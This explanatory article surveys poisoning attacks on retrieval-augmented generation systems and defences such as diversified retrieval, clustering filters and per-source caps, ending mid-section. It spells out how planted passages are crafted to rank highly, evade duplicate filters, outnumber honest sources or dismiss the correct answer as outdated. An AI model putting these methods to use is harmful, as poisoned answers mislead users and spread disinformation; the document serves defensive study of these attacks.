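# Retrieval diversification and group consensus tests against majority manipulation in retrieval-augmented generation

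## How an attacker gains a majority of the retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model bases its answer to a question on passages that a search step has fetched from an outside collection. Bing Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work this way. RAG gives a model access to recent or specialised material without retraining, but anyone who can write to the collection can also influence the answers. In majority manipulation, an attacker steers an answer by supplying most of the passages the model reads, or most of what the system counts as support.

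Researchers have proposed two kinds of defence. Retrieval diversification selects passages that differ in wording, origin or stance, so that one party's text cannot easily fill the list. Group consensus tests compare the passages singly, in pairs or in groups of k, and accept an answer only if enough of them agree. The term "group consensus test" describes several published methods and is not the name of any one of them.

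### How a RAG system answers a question

The builder of the system starts with a corpus, the collection of documents, and cuts it into passages of perhaps a hundred words each. An encoder, usually a small neural network, turns every passage into an embedding: a list of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings lie close together. When a question q arrives, the system embeds it too and scores each passage p by how similar the two embeddings are:

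s(q, p) = sim(E(q), E(p))

E is the encoder, and sim is usually a dot product or cosine similarity. The retriever returns the N passages with the highest scores, and experiments often set N to 5 or 10. The system puts these passages and the question into one prompt, often with an instruction to say so if the passages do not contain the answer, and the language model generates a reply. No step checks who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

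Suppose a user asks "where did the Titanic sink" and the retriever returns N = 10 passages. Six of them, from two websites, give the Pacific as the location. The other four, from three websites, correctly give the North Atlantic. If one attacker wrote all six Pacific passages, the number of retrieved passages supplied by the attacker is m = 6, and the poison share is f = m/N = 0.6. A model that tends to follow the majority of its passages will answer "the Pacific".

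### PoisonedRAG

Corpus poisoning is the planting of passages in the collection that a RAG system searches. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) turned it into an attack on particular answers, in which the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then plants a few passages so that the system gives that answer. The attacker in the study cannot read the corpus, inspect the language model or query it. In the black-box version, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the system's builder uses a public retriever. In both versions, the attacker can only add text to the corpus, by editing Wikipedia, publishing pages that a crawler will collect, or writing to a company's files as an insider.

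A planted passage must score high enough to enter the top N for the target question (the retrieval condition) and make the model produce the attacker's answer when given that passage alone (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues tested passages built for one or both conditions on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset. Passages built only for retrieval took every slot in the top five but produced the attacker's answer on only 3% of questions. Passages built only to mislead took about half the slots and succeeded on 69% of questions. Passages built for both took 96% of the slots and succeeded on 97%.

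That last figure comes from the main experiment, which planted five passages for each of 100 questions and set N at 5. The team repeated it on two more datasets, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and with eight language models of the time, including GPT-4. In the black-box setting, the attack success rate (the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer) ranged from 88% to 99%. In this founding result of the field, however, the planted passages could fill nearly all the retrieval slots, since there were five of them for five slots.

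A further test is more informative about majorities. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted:

| Planted passages among the five retrieved | Poison share f | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
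| 5 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The attack succeeds more often as the share of poisoned passages grows, but the success rate does not jump when the attacker goes from two of five passages to three and gains a majority. An undefended model does not choose its answer by counting the passages that support it, and two planted passages out of five already succeeded on at least about two thirds of the questions. A majority matters once a defence does count passages, because the defence then picks the answer that more than half of them support.

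### Majorities of the corpus, of the list and of the sources

The word "majority" can refer to the corpus, the retrieved passages or the apparent sources, and people discussing RAG security often switch between these meanings mid-argument.

An attacker can gain a majority of the retrieved passages by planting a tiny fraction of the corpus. The Natural Questions corpus held 2,681,468 passages, so five planted ones made up about one in 540,000. Zou and colleagues also attacked a chatbot built on 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, where five planted passages are about one in four million, and still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions in the black-box setting. Corpus size matters so little because the retriever ranks passages separately for each question. A planted passage gets in if it outscores the Nth-best honest passage for that question, however many passages the corpus holds on other subjects.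 The attack is also hard to notice because planted passages rarely appear for other questions. In a check on 1,000 untargeted questions, black-box passages turned up for 0.3% and changed none of the answers.

An attacker has a majority of the retrieved passages when their share, f, is above one half, as in the Titanic list. Most defences in this field set their limits in terms of f.

The result changes if the system counts apparent sources, such as websites, instead of passages. The Pacific leads six to four by passages but trails two to three by websites, so a system that gives each site one vote would answer correctly. If the attacker puts the same story on two more sites, the Pacific leads four to three. Websites are only a stand-in for origins, the parties or evidence that passages ultimately come from. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, measured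 a version of this problem across 432 RAG configurations, some with one database and some with two. In their regression, the presence of a second database in itself lowered attack success by about 4 percentage points, while poisoning it as well as the first raised attack success by about 6. The second database held a replica of the same dataset, so the extra support for the false answer did not come from independent evidence.

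### The dispute over what a majority costs

Several defence papers assume that most retrieved passages are clean because flooding the database with poisoned ones would be impractical. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) assumes a poison share below one half and calls attacks that need a majority impractical, because the attacker would have to insert and maintain many passages. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a clean majority and cites the "prohibitive costs" of heavily poisoning a RAG database. But its proof concerns the number of planted passages among those retrieved, which can be large even when the database as a whole is almost clean.

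In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise PoisonedRAG as costly and conspicuous because its passages must outnumber those that give the correct answer. They do not estimate the cost. For 50 questions from Natural Questions, they had GPT-4o-mini judge which of the top five passages were truly relevant, and for most questions fewer than three were. They take this as a sign that planting five passages is excessive. It also suggests that three would often be enough, since there are usually no more than two relevant passages to outnumber.

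An attacker can gain a majority more easily where text enters the corpus directly, as in a wiki or a shared company folder. The number of passages needed there depends on how many good honest passages exist for the targeted question, and an obscure question may have only one or two. A majority is harder to gain in open web search, where a page must first rank well against established sites. Zou and colleagues did not face this obstacle because they inserted their passages straight into the corpus. Gaining a majority would probably take more effort for a question about a famous shipwreck than for one about the founding date of a small firm.

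Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, do not assume an honest majority and let planted passages outnumber honest ones by up to four to one. At that ratio, the attack on Google's Gemini succeeded on 89% of Natural Questions items with no defence, on 69% with RobustRAG, an earlier defence that votes over passages, and on 2% with their own filter. This result is compatible with Choudhary and colleagues' point that no method can guarantee robustness against a majority without some outside source of truth. Six passages for the Pacific and four for the North Atlantic could be six planted and four honest, or six honest and four planted, and a rule that uses only the text cannot be right in both cases. The filter of Kim and colleagues gets round this by assuming that planted passages resemble one another more closely than honest ones do. This worked against the attacks they tried,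 but an attacker who knows of the assumption can vary the wording.

### Attacks that need no majority

CorruptRAG, an attack designed by Zhang and colleagues, plants a single passage per question. The attacker has to know the correct answer, because the passage presents that answer as outdated, which makes the honest passages in the prompt look as if they repeat an old error. With N = 5 (f = 0.2), one version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 89% to 97% of Natural Questions items across four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, compared with 52% to 69% for PoisonedRAG limited to one passage. CorruptRAG did about as well with N = 30, where a single passage is roughly 3% of the list.

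When Zhang and colleagues supplied extra correct knowledge as a defence, the success rate of one-passage PoisonedRAG fell from 69% to 14%, but that of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80%. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues) and *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) describe other attacks that also use a single passage. The passage in *DenialRAG* names the correct answer and then denies it.

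These attacks limit what any defence against majorities can achieve. Suppose a diversification rule replaces five of the six Pacific passages in the Titanic list with honest ones. The attacker now holds one slot in ten, but a model that reads all ten passages in one prompt may still give the attacker's answer if that passage includes a reason to disregard the others. Having the model answer from each passage separately and then taking a vote prevents one passage from affecting how the model reads the rest. This helps only if enough honest passages contain the answer, and the count of relevant passages in Natural Questions gives reason to doubt that they do.

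### Attack rates on newer models and fuller pipelines

The 90% figure comes from language models of 2023 and a bare pipeline, neither of which is typical now. Many working systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the list before the language model sees it. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained one on clean data only and appended the question to every candidate, so that planted passages gained no advantage by containing it. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and those of two versions of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0% and from 85.0% to 27.2%. But when the same team wrote passages to suit the reranker, the success rate was high again, even with a single planted document. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) identifies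 a related weakness of older attacks, which is that they optimise a whole document that a real pipeline then cuts into chunks. It also presents an attack that allows for the cutting.

Poisoning still appears to work on recent language models, but success rates vary widely. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested five models on 15 attack scenarios and reports success rates of 46.7% for GPT-5.3, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% for Llama 4. With 15 scenarios, each one moves a model's rate by almost 7 percentage points. The study also scores leaked payloads and safety violations, so its definition of success may be broader than a wrong answer to a factual question. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five single-passage attacks on eight models from four vendors and found that none was strongest everywhere. Each of the five defences they tried failed against some attacks in some settings. Pereira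 and colleagues found attack success about 17 percentage points higher with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout, which declined to answer more often.

### Measuring success and failure

Accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly. Accuracy and the attack success rate do not add up to 100%, because a system can also abstain or give some other wrong answer. If asked where the Titanic sank, it might say "the Pacific", "the North Atlantic", "the sources disagree, so I cannot tell" or "the Indian Ocean". Only "the Pacific", the attacker's chosen answer, counts towards attack success. A defence that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so Tan and colleagues ask for low attack success subject to a minimum accuracy.

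Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, count all four outcomes. Their attacker plants six passages per question, worded differently so that they pass as separate sources. In one test they fixed the ten retrieved passages at six planted, two that support the correct answer and two fillers, which is close to the Titanic list. Two of their five models show why the full count matters:

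| Model and condition | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no attack | 46.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, six of ten planted | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no attack | 44.9% | 0.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, six of ten planted | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 41.0% |

The two models have the same attack success rate, but they would fail quite differently in use, since one mostly abstains and the other mostly gives wrong answers that the attacker did not plant. Some of those wrong answers are replies that reached a length limit. Readers also need the rows without an attack, because both models abstained or erred on more than half the questions even then.

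Lee and Kim's 21% is not directly comparable with Zou and colleagues' 84% at the same poison share. Lee and Kim count only exact matches with the attacker's answer, and they allow up to two of the six planted passages to support only the correct answer. Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply. When they judged GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions by reading them, the attack's success rate was 92% instead of 97%.

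The scoring rule can also change which defence looks best. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without poison and with and without a defence, and separated replies that only mention the attacker's answer from replies that endorse it. Defences that stopped some attacks also introduced the attacker's answer where it had not appeared without them, and the ranking of defences changed with the scoring criterion. For example, a rule that searches for the word "Pacific" would count the reply "two sites say the Pacific, but the ship sank in the North Atlantic" as a successful attack, even though the reply gives the correct answer.

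## Choosing passages that differ in content

The oldest form of retrieval diversification, like the filter of Kim and colleagues, relies on one attacker's passages being similar to each other. It compares the candidate passages with one another and removes or lowers the score of any that repeat what is already on the list. It needs no information about who published a passage, so it can run on any corpus.

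### Removing near-duplicates

The simplest filter removes exact copies. Zou and colleagues tested it against PoisonedRAG by computing a hash of every text in the corpus and deleting texts with matching hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the text changes. The attack success rate stayed the same on all three datasets because GPT-4 had written each planted passage separately, with different wording each time.

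A near-duplicate filter removes passages that differ only slightly from one another. One common measure of similarity is the Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that two passages share divided by the number that appear in either. "The Titanic sank in the Pacific" and "The Titanic went down in the Pacific" share four words out of seven, an overlap of 0.57, so a filter that removes pairs at 0.60 or above would keep both. A filter that compares embeddings can catch such rewordings, but it may also remove honest passages about the same fact, because their embeddings are close too.

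Honest corpora also contain a lot of repetition. *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming* (Lu and Sidiropoulos, 2026) points out that news outlets republish each other's articles, and the copies crowd other relevant passages out of the retrieved list. Removing them makes room for new information. But a duplicate filter normally keeps one passage from each set of copies, so an attacker who posts six copies still has one in the list, and attacks such as CorruptRAG need only one.

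### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a method with no fixed cut-off. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) builds the list one passage at a time and weighs each candidate's relevance against its similarity to the passages already chosen. If S is the set chosen so far, a remaining passage p receives the score

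MMR(p) = λ · s(q, p) − (1 − λ) · max sim(p, p′), where the maximum runs over all p′ in S.

The candidate with the highest score joins S, and the process repeats until the list is full. MMR reproduces the ordinary relevance ranking when λ = 1 and ranks passages only by how much they differ from the rest when λ = 0. *Vector Retrieval with Similarity and Diversity* (Gao, Deng and Zhang, 2024) reports that many implementations set λ to 0.5 by default and that MMR is widely available in vector databases and in RAG toolkits such as LangChain and LlamaIndex.

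Suppose that λ = 0.5 and the list already contains one attack passage. This is likely, since the first choice goes to the most relevant passage and attackers write for relevance. The next place could go to an honest passage or to a second attack passage, which may be a near-copy of the first or a rewording of it:

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the chosen passage | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
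| Attack passage, near-copy | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.445 − 0.475 = −0.03 |
| Honest passage | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.400 − 0.250 = 0.15 |
| Attack passage, reworded | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.445 − 0.275 = 0.17 |

The near-copy scores well below the honest passage, but the reworded passage scores above it. With equal weights, the attack passage's 0.09 lead in relevance offsets up to 0.09 of extra similarity, so it outranks the honest passage whenever its similarity to the first attack passage is below 0.59. MMR also does not consider which answer a passage supports, unlike a quota that reserves places for each side of a disputed claim.

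Lowering λ makes the attacker's task harder. At λ = 0.3 the honest passage wins narrowly, with −0.110 against −0.118. But a passage about the ship's dinner menus, with relevance 0.45 and similarity 0.20, now beats them both with −0.005. At λ = 0.5 it would have scored 0.125 and lost to both. Gao and colleagues make the same complaint about MMR in ordinary use. They say that the best λ varies from case to case and can't be known in advance, and that a strong preference for diversity brings in passages that have little to do with the question.

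### Determinantal point processes

MMR compares a candidate only with the most similar passage already chosen. A determinantal point process scores the whole set at once. Physicists introduced these models to describe particles that repel one another, and Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, used them to pick sentences for a summary. Each passage i has a quality r_i, for which a RAG system can use its relevance, and each pair has a similarity. Together they fill a matrix L with the entries

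L_ij = r_i · sim(i, j) · r_j

The probability of choosing a set Y is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to Y, which splits into two factors:

det(L_Y) = (product of r_i² over the set) × det(sim_Y)

The first factor grows with the quality of the passages and the second with their diversity. For two passages, the second factor is 1 − sim², which is 0 for copies and 1 for passages with nothing in common. Geometrically, each passage is an arrow whose length is its quality, and the determinant is the squared volume the arrows span, so two arrows that point the same way give a determinant of 0 however long they are. The system looks for the set with the largest determinant. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, meaning no fast general method is known, so implementations usually add one passage at a time, choosing whichever makes the determinant largest.

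The determinant leads to the same choices as MMR in the Titanic example. With relevance as quality, adding the near-copy multiplies the determinant by 0.89² × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.08, compared with 0.48 for the honest passage and 0.55 for the reworded attack passage. Scoring the whole set does not help the honest passage later in the selection either. Suppose the attacker has six passages, each with relevance 0.89 and a similarity of 0.55 to every other, and the honest passage has a similarity of 0.50 to all of them. Once five attack passages are in the list, adding the sixth multiplies the determinant by 0.42, while adding the honest one multiplies it by 0.39. Both methods would therefore choose all six attack passages before the honest one.

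Both methods also penalise honest passages that repeat each other, which can remove evidence an answer needs. In *Scaling DPPs for RAG*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a plain determinant to questions that draw on several news articles. With one common encoder, the share of the needed evidence found in ten selected passages fell from 59% to 42%. It rose to 69% after they trained a small extra network to recognise passages that complement each other.

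### Copies and reworded passages in the sybil benchmark

Lee and Kim measured how much rewording helps an attacker. Their benchmark contains 2,982 groups of six sybil passages, which pose as separate sources but come from one party. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the passages, with instructions to vary the wording, and a second model checked that each group supported the chosen wrong answer. Within a group, the average Jaccard overlap is 0.32 and the highest is 0.60. For comparison, they also built groups of six near-identical copies, and ran several filters on both versions for a subset of 500 questions:

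| Filter | Groups of copies flagged | Varied groups flagged | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of 0.60 or more | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Embedding similarity of 0.90 or more | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of 0.95 or more | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of 0.99 or more | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The word-overlap filter is useless against varied passages. The embedding filter looks much better at a setting of 0.95, flagging most varied groups and few honest pairs. But its false-alarm rate is per pair, and a list of ten passages contains 45 pairs. If all ten were honest passages on one topic and the pairs behaved independently, about 56% of lists would contain at least one false alarm. The varied passages were also designed to differ only in wording, so an attacker who designed them to differ in their embeddings might evade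 this filter more often. Another filter, which measures how predictable a text is, flagged 99% of varied groups, but this result is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate for honest text.

Lee and Kim then put either six copies or six varied passages into the fixed lists of ten described earlier, so that no filter or ranking could keep them out. Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions when the passages were copies and 22.8% when they varied. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 15.4 to 22.4 percentage points. A filter that removes copies therefore removes only the weaker of the two attacks.

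Although copies produced the attacker's chosen answer less often than varied passages, Qwen also answered fewer questions correctly with copies (16.4% against 19.2%). With copies, it abstained more often (38.2% against 30.8%) and gave more wrong answers that nobody had planted (41.4% against 27.2%). Removing copies may therefore still be worthwhile for an operator who cares about correct answers as well as hijacked ones. The experiment does not establish why varied passages produce the attacker's answer more often. The model may treat different wordings as separate confirmation. Alternatively, six copies of an unconvincing text may all fail, while six different texts give the attacker six chances. The comparison covers one model and one mix of passages, and fully identical groups are an extreme case. Lee and Kim place PoisonedRAG's passages somewhere between their two versions.

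### GuardRAG

A duplicate filter keeps one passage from a group of similar ones. GuardRAG removes the whole group. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, start from the observation that planted passages cluster. Across 900 combinations of question and attack, the planted passages were on average closer to each other than to the honest ones in 896. The defence then works in three stages, none of which calls the language model:

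1. The system retrieves ten passages instead of five. Where two have an embedding similarity of 0.98 or more, it keeps only the higher-ranked one.
2. It measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap between consecutive values. The midpoint of that gap becomes the threshold for the question. A clustering algorithm then keeps merging the closest groups of passages until the average distance between groups exceeds the threshold.
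3. It scores every cluster of three or more passages by multiplying its relevance to the question, the logarithm of its size plus one, and its tightness. It removes the cluster with the highest score, and the language model answers from the rest.

One example question in the study is what title a football statistics body gave the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel in 1992. Five planted passages give the wrong answer, "World's Best Defender". Their nearest-neighbour distances lie between 0.32 and 0.36, and the next smallest distance is 0.61, so the threshold falls at 0.49. The planted passages form one cluster, and the other five passages stay separate. GuardRAG removes the cluster, and the model gives the correct answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper".

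The ablation, which tests the system with parts switched off, used three planted passages per question, HotpotQA and the older model Llama 2 13B:

| Version | Passages retrieved | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 | 76% | 22% |
| No defence | 10 | 74% | 26% |
| Clustering and pruning only | 5 | 8% | 60% |
| Full GuardRAG | 10 | 3% | 86% |

Pruning accounts for nearly all of the fall in attack success. Retrieving more passages does little by itself, but it raises accuracy from 60% to 86% when combined with pruning, because removing three passages from a list of five leaves only two to answer from. With five planted passages and GPT-4o, GuardRAG cut attack success on HotpotQA from 30% to 8%. But Jiao and colleagues planted at most five passages per question, so a list of ten always had room for at least five others. An attacker who planted ten could fill the whole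 list.

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. First, the pattern may be too faint to detect when only a few planted passages reach the list. Because GuardRAG sets a minimum cluster size, it never removes one or two planted passages that stand apart from the rest. It therefore offers no protection against CorruptRAG and other single-passage attacks, unless the planted passage falls into a larger cluster. Second, passages written to evade GuardRAG can scatter enough to escape detection. In one such test, the attack still succeeded on 23% of questions.

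The other weakness is that genuine passages can resemble each other as closely as planted ones do. Jiao and colleagues tested this on lists without poisoned passages. Adding near-identical copies of correct passages left accuracy at 90%, since the duplicate filter removed most of them. Adding paraphrases of correct passages lowered accuracy to 72%. The paraphrases were too different for the duplicate filter to catch but similar enough to form a cluster, and GuardRAG pruned an average of 3.6 passages per question.

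Honest and planted passages can also end up in the same cluster. For a question about which county the Pennsylvania town of Macungie is in, the list contained five planted passages, four honest ones and an apartment listing. The threshold was 0.697, and the first nine passages merged into one cluster, so GuardRAG deleted all nine and left only the apartment listing. The model still named the right county, presumably from memory, and the accuracy figures count the answer as correct even though GuardRAG had deleted the evidence for it. GuardRAG also has a safety limit: if the threshold is above 0.702, it forms no clusters and keeps every passage. A slightly larger gap between the distances would therefore have left all five planted passages in the list.

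The scoring formula can penalize honest agreement because it gives larger clusters higher scores. Suppose six honest passages say that the Titanic sank in the North Atlantic and three planted ones say the Pacific. If the two clusters are equally relevant and equally tight, the honest one scores about 40% higher, and GuardRAG removes it. GuardRAG removes the right cluster only if the planted passages are tighter than the honest ones by enough to outweigh any difference in size. They usually were in the attacks Jiao and colleagues tried, but this seems less likely to hold for encyclopedic facts, which many honest sites state in nearly the same words.

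### ShieldRAG

ShieldRAG varies the search instead of comparing the passages that one search returns. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, designed it for mixed attacks, in which planted passages for the same question come from different methods and may not form a single cluster. It has three stages:

1. The system retrieves five passages and discards those that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question, because an attacker may have copied the question into a passage to raise its rank. The language model then answers the question from each remaining passage alone, which yields a set of candidate answers.
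2. The model rewrites the question once for each candidate answer. For the Titanic, one new query might ask about a sinking in the Pacific and another about a sinking in the North Atlantic. The system retrieves five passages for each query, excludes those that produced the candidate answers and applies the word filter again.
3. The model strips irrelevant and unsupported claims from the new passages. It separately writes down what it already knows about the question, and then answers from these two texts. It does not see the candidate answers at this point.

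Wei and colleagues removed each component in turn, using Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Natural Questions items with five planted passages per question from a mixture of three attacks:

| Version | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full ShieldRAG | 77% | 5% |
| One query from a single candidate answer | 60% | 22% |
| No exclusion of passages already used | 64% | 19% |
| No stripping of unsupported claims | 62% | 10% |
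| No separate statement of the model's own knowledge | 68% | 14% |
| No word filter | 70% | 12% |

The two components that diversify the evidence affect attack success the most. When the model reads all the first-round passages together and picks one candidate answer, the planted passages can determine what the system searches for next. Without the exclusion rule, the second search mostly finds the same planted passages again. At least one turned up for 96% of questions, compared with 58% under the full system.

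That 58% is still high. One likely reason is that the exclusion rule covers only passages that survived the first word filter, so a rewritten query can retrieve a planted passage that the filter discarded. In a related test on HotpotQA, only about one of the five planted passages per question survived the first filter on average, so most of the planted passages could be retrieved again.

The accuracy figures also depend heavily on what the model already knew. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of the Natural Questions items correctly, more than the 77% it reached with ShieldRAG and five planted passages. The corresponding figures were 82% and 80% on MS MARCO, and 56% and 57% on HotpotQA. Retrieval helped when the corpus was clean, with ShieldRAG reaching 87% on Natural Questions. But under the heaviest attack, a system that ignored its passages would have done about as well. The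 tests are therefore weak evidence of how ShieldRAG would perform on questions the model cannot answer from memory, such as those about recent events or a company's own files, and people use RAG largely for such questions. ShieldRAG also took four to five times as long as a plain system.

Wei and colleagues note that the second search needs enough clean evidence elsewhere in the corpus, and that excluding passages already used does not guarantee that the new ones are independent or harmless. Because the rule does not exclude other passages by the same writer, a query about the Titanic sinking in the Pacific could bring up a seventh page by the same attacker, which ShieldRAG would treat as new evidence.

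## Limiting how many passages come from one origin

ShieldRAG can count another page from the same attacker as new evidence because it does not consider who wrote a passage. An origin cap takes authorship into account by limiting how many places in the retrieved list one origin can fill, regardless of the passages' content or wording.

### A cap applied to the Titanic list

The system first retrieves more candidates than it needs, perhaps 50 for a list of ten, and labels each with an origin. The origin can be the website, the author, the owner of the site or the upstream document the text was copied from. The system then works down the ranking and adds a passage only if the list contains fewer than c passages from the same origin, continuing until the list is full.

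Google already applies a similar limit in web search. According to its guide to ranking systems, it shows at most two listings per site in the top results, except in searches where more seem especially relevant. It generally counts subdomains as part of the root domain, so a site owner usually cannot avoid the limit by using them.

With c = 1, each of the five websites keeps one passage. The attacker's passages drop from six to two and the correct ones from four to three, so the correct answer leads, as it does with one vote per site. Passages ranked 11th or lower then fill the five free places. These are less relevant, and some may come from other sites that the attacker owns.

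Now suppose the attacker had put each of the six passages on a different site. A cap of one passage per site admits all six but removes one of the four honest passages, because two of them share a site. The attacker's share of the passages that give an answer rises from 60% (six of ten) to 67% (six of nine), so the cap makes the attack stronger.

Lee and Kim tested five models on fixed lists of ten passages, six of them planted. If each planted passage had come from a different site, a cap of one passage per site would have removed none of them, so the results suggest how much damage an attack could do despite the cap. The models answered between 31% and 47% of questions correctly without an attack, but only between 12% and 19% with these lists.

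A cap therefore changes what the attacker has to pay for. Without a cap, all m planted passages can sit on one site. With a cap of c, they need at least m/c identities, rounded up, where an identity is whatever the cap counts, such as a domain or a user account:

cost of the attack = m × (price of a passage) + ⌈m/c⌉ × (price of an identity)

Language models have made passages very easy to write, so the cap helps only if identities are expensive or someone verifies them. If h honest origins support the correct answer and each origin is limited to one passage (c = 1), the attacker needs h + 1 identities for a majority. For an obscure question, that may be only two or three.

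### The price of an identity

User accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account on more than 500 platforms. Min (2025) reports in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* that prices start at about 8 cents. Verification costs more in Japan and Australia because of SIM card prices and photo identification rules, so platforms and governments have some influence over the price.

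A website that ranks well is harder to obtain than an account. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) value the search engine optimisation industry, which helps sites rank higher, at more than $80 billion a year. A new domain costs a few dollars, but it does not count as an identity under a cap until its pages reach the candidate list.

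The operator of a closed collection can decide who is allowed to be a source. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested this with building regulations. One layer of its defence compared each document's hash with a list of approved documents and excluded everything else. It was the most effective layer in the study and completely stopped attacks that worked through retrieved passages. The attacks that still succeeded used descriptions in the graph of linked facts that LightRAG, the RAG system under test, also builds from its documents. New amendments are what users of regulations most need, but a hash check cannot distinguish a genuine amendment from a poisoned new document, so somebody has to read each new document before it goes on the list.

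### One operator with many sites

The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 of them. The network writes nothing itself and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, says the French agency Viginum traced the management of the whole network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

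A cap by root domain would catch part of this network. NATO.News-Pravda.com, Trump.News-Pravda.com and Macron.News-Pravda.com share a root domain and would count as one site. But according to a copy of NewsGuard's audit in the AI Incident Database, about 40 of the sites are named after Ukrainian cities and regions, such as News-Kiev.ru and Kherson-News.ru. Each would count separately. Ordinary companies can also get around such a limit unintentionally. When Google introduced its own limit, Indeed.com, Indeed.co.uk and ca.Indeed.com still appeared together in one set of results, according to BrightEdge's *Google emphasizes diversity in search results*.

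A cap by owner would treat all 150 sites as one origin, but applying it requires knowing who owns them. A state agency had to investigate to find out who owned the Pravda network's sites. A retriever cannot investigate ownership in the second or so before the system answers, so an owner cap can only use lists that investigators have already compiled, which will not include new sites.

Estimates of how often the network's content reaches chatbot users differ widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) cites a later audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, in which 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. That audit used only 13 prompts, and the two teams asked different questions, so neither result is a good estimate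 for chatbot use in general.

The evidence on the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation, is more detailed. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner Group, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at the British think tank Demos turned 50 false narratives from ten of the foundation's articles into prompts in English, German and French, and put them to models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. All five cited the foundation favourably at least once. Of the responses, 16.6% endorsed its claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctions on the source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in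 some way.

Carl Miller, who led the research, writes in *AI Manipulation* (2026) that the 3,000 responses cited the foundation's material through 437 links across a group of sites that reinforce one another. The Demos report calls this "synthetic laundering". A cap on passages per site would apply to each of these sites separately, so the group as a whole could exceed it.

These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers built every prompt from a propaganda narrative. OpenAI also replied that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was available only to developers and has since been retired. The study did not vary the number of sites, so it cannot show whether spreading the material across more of them made the models more likely to accept it. It does show that one organisation's claims reached AI answers through many sites, which a per-site cap handles badly.

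### Copied news and shared platforms

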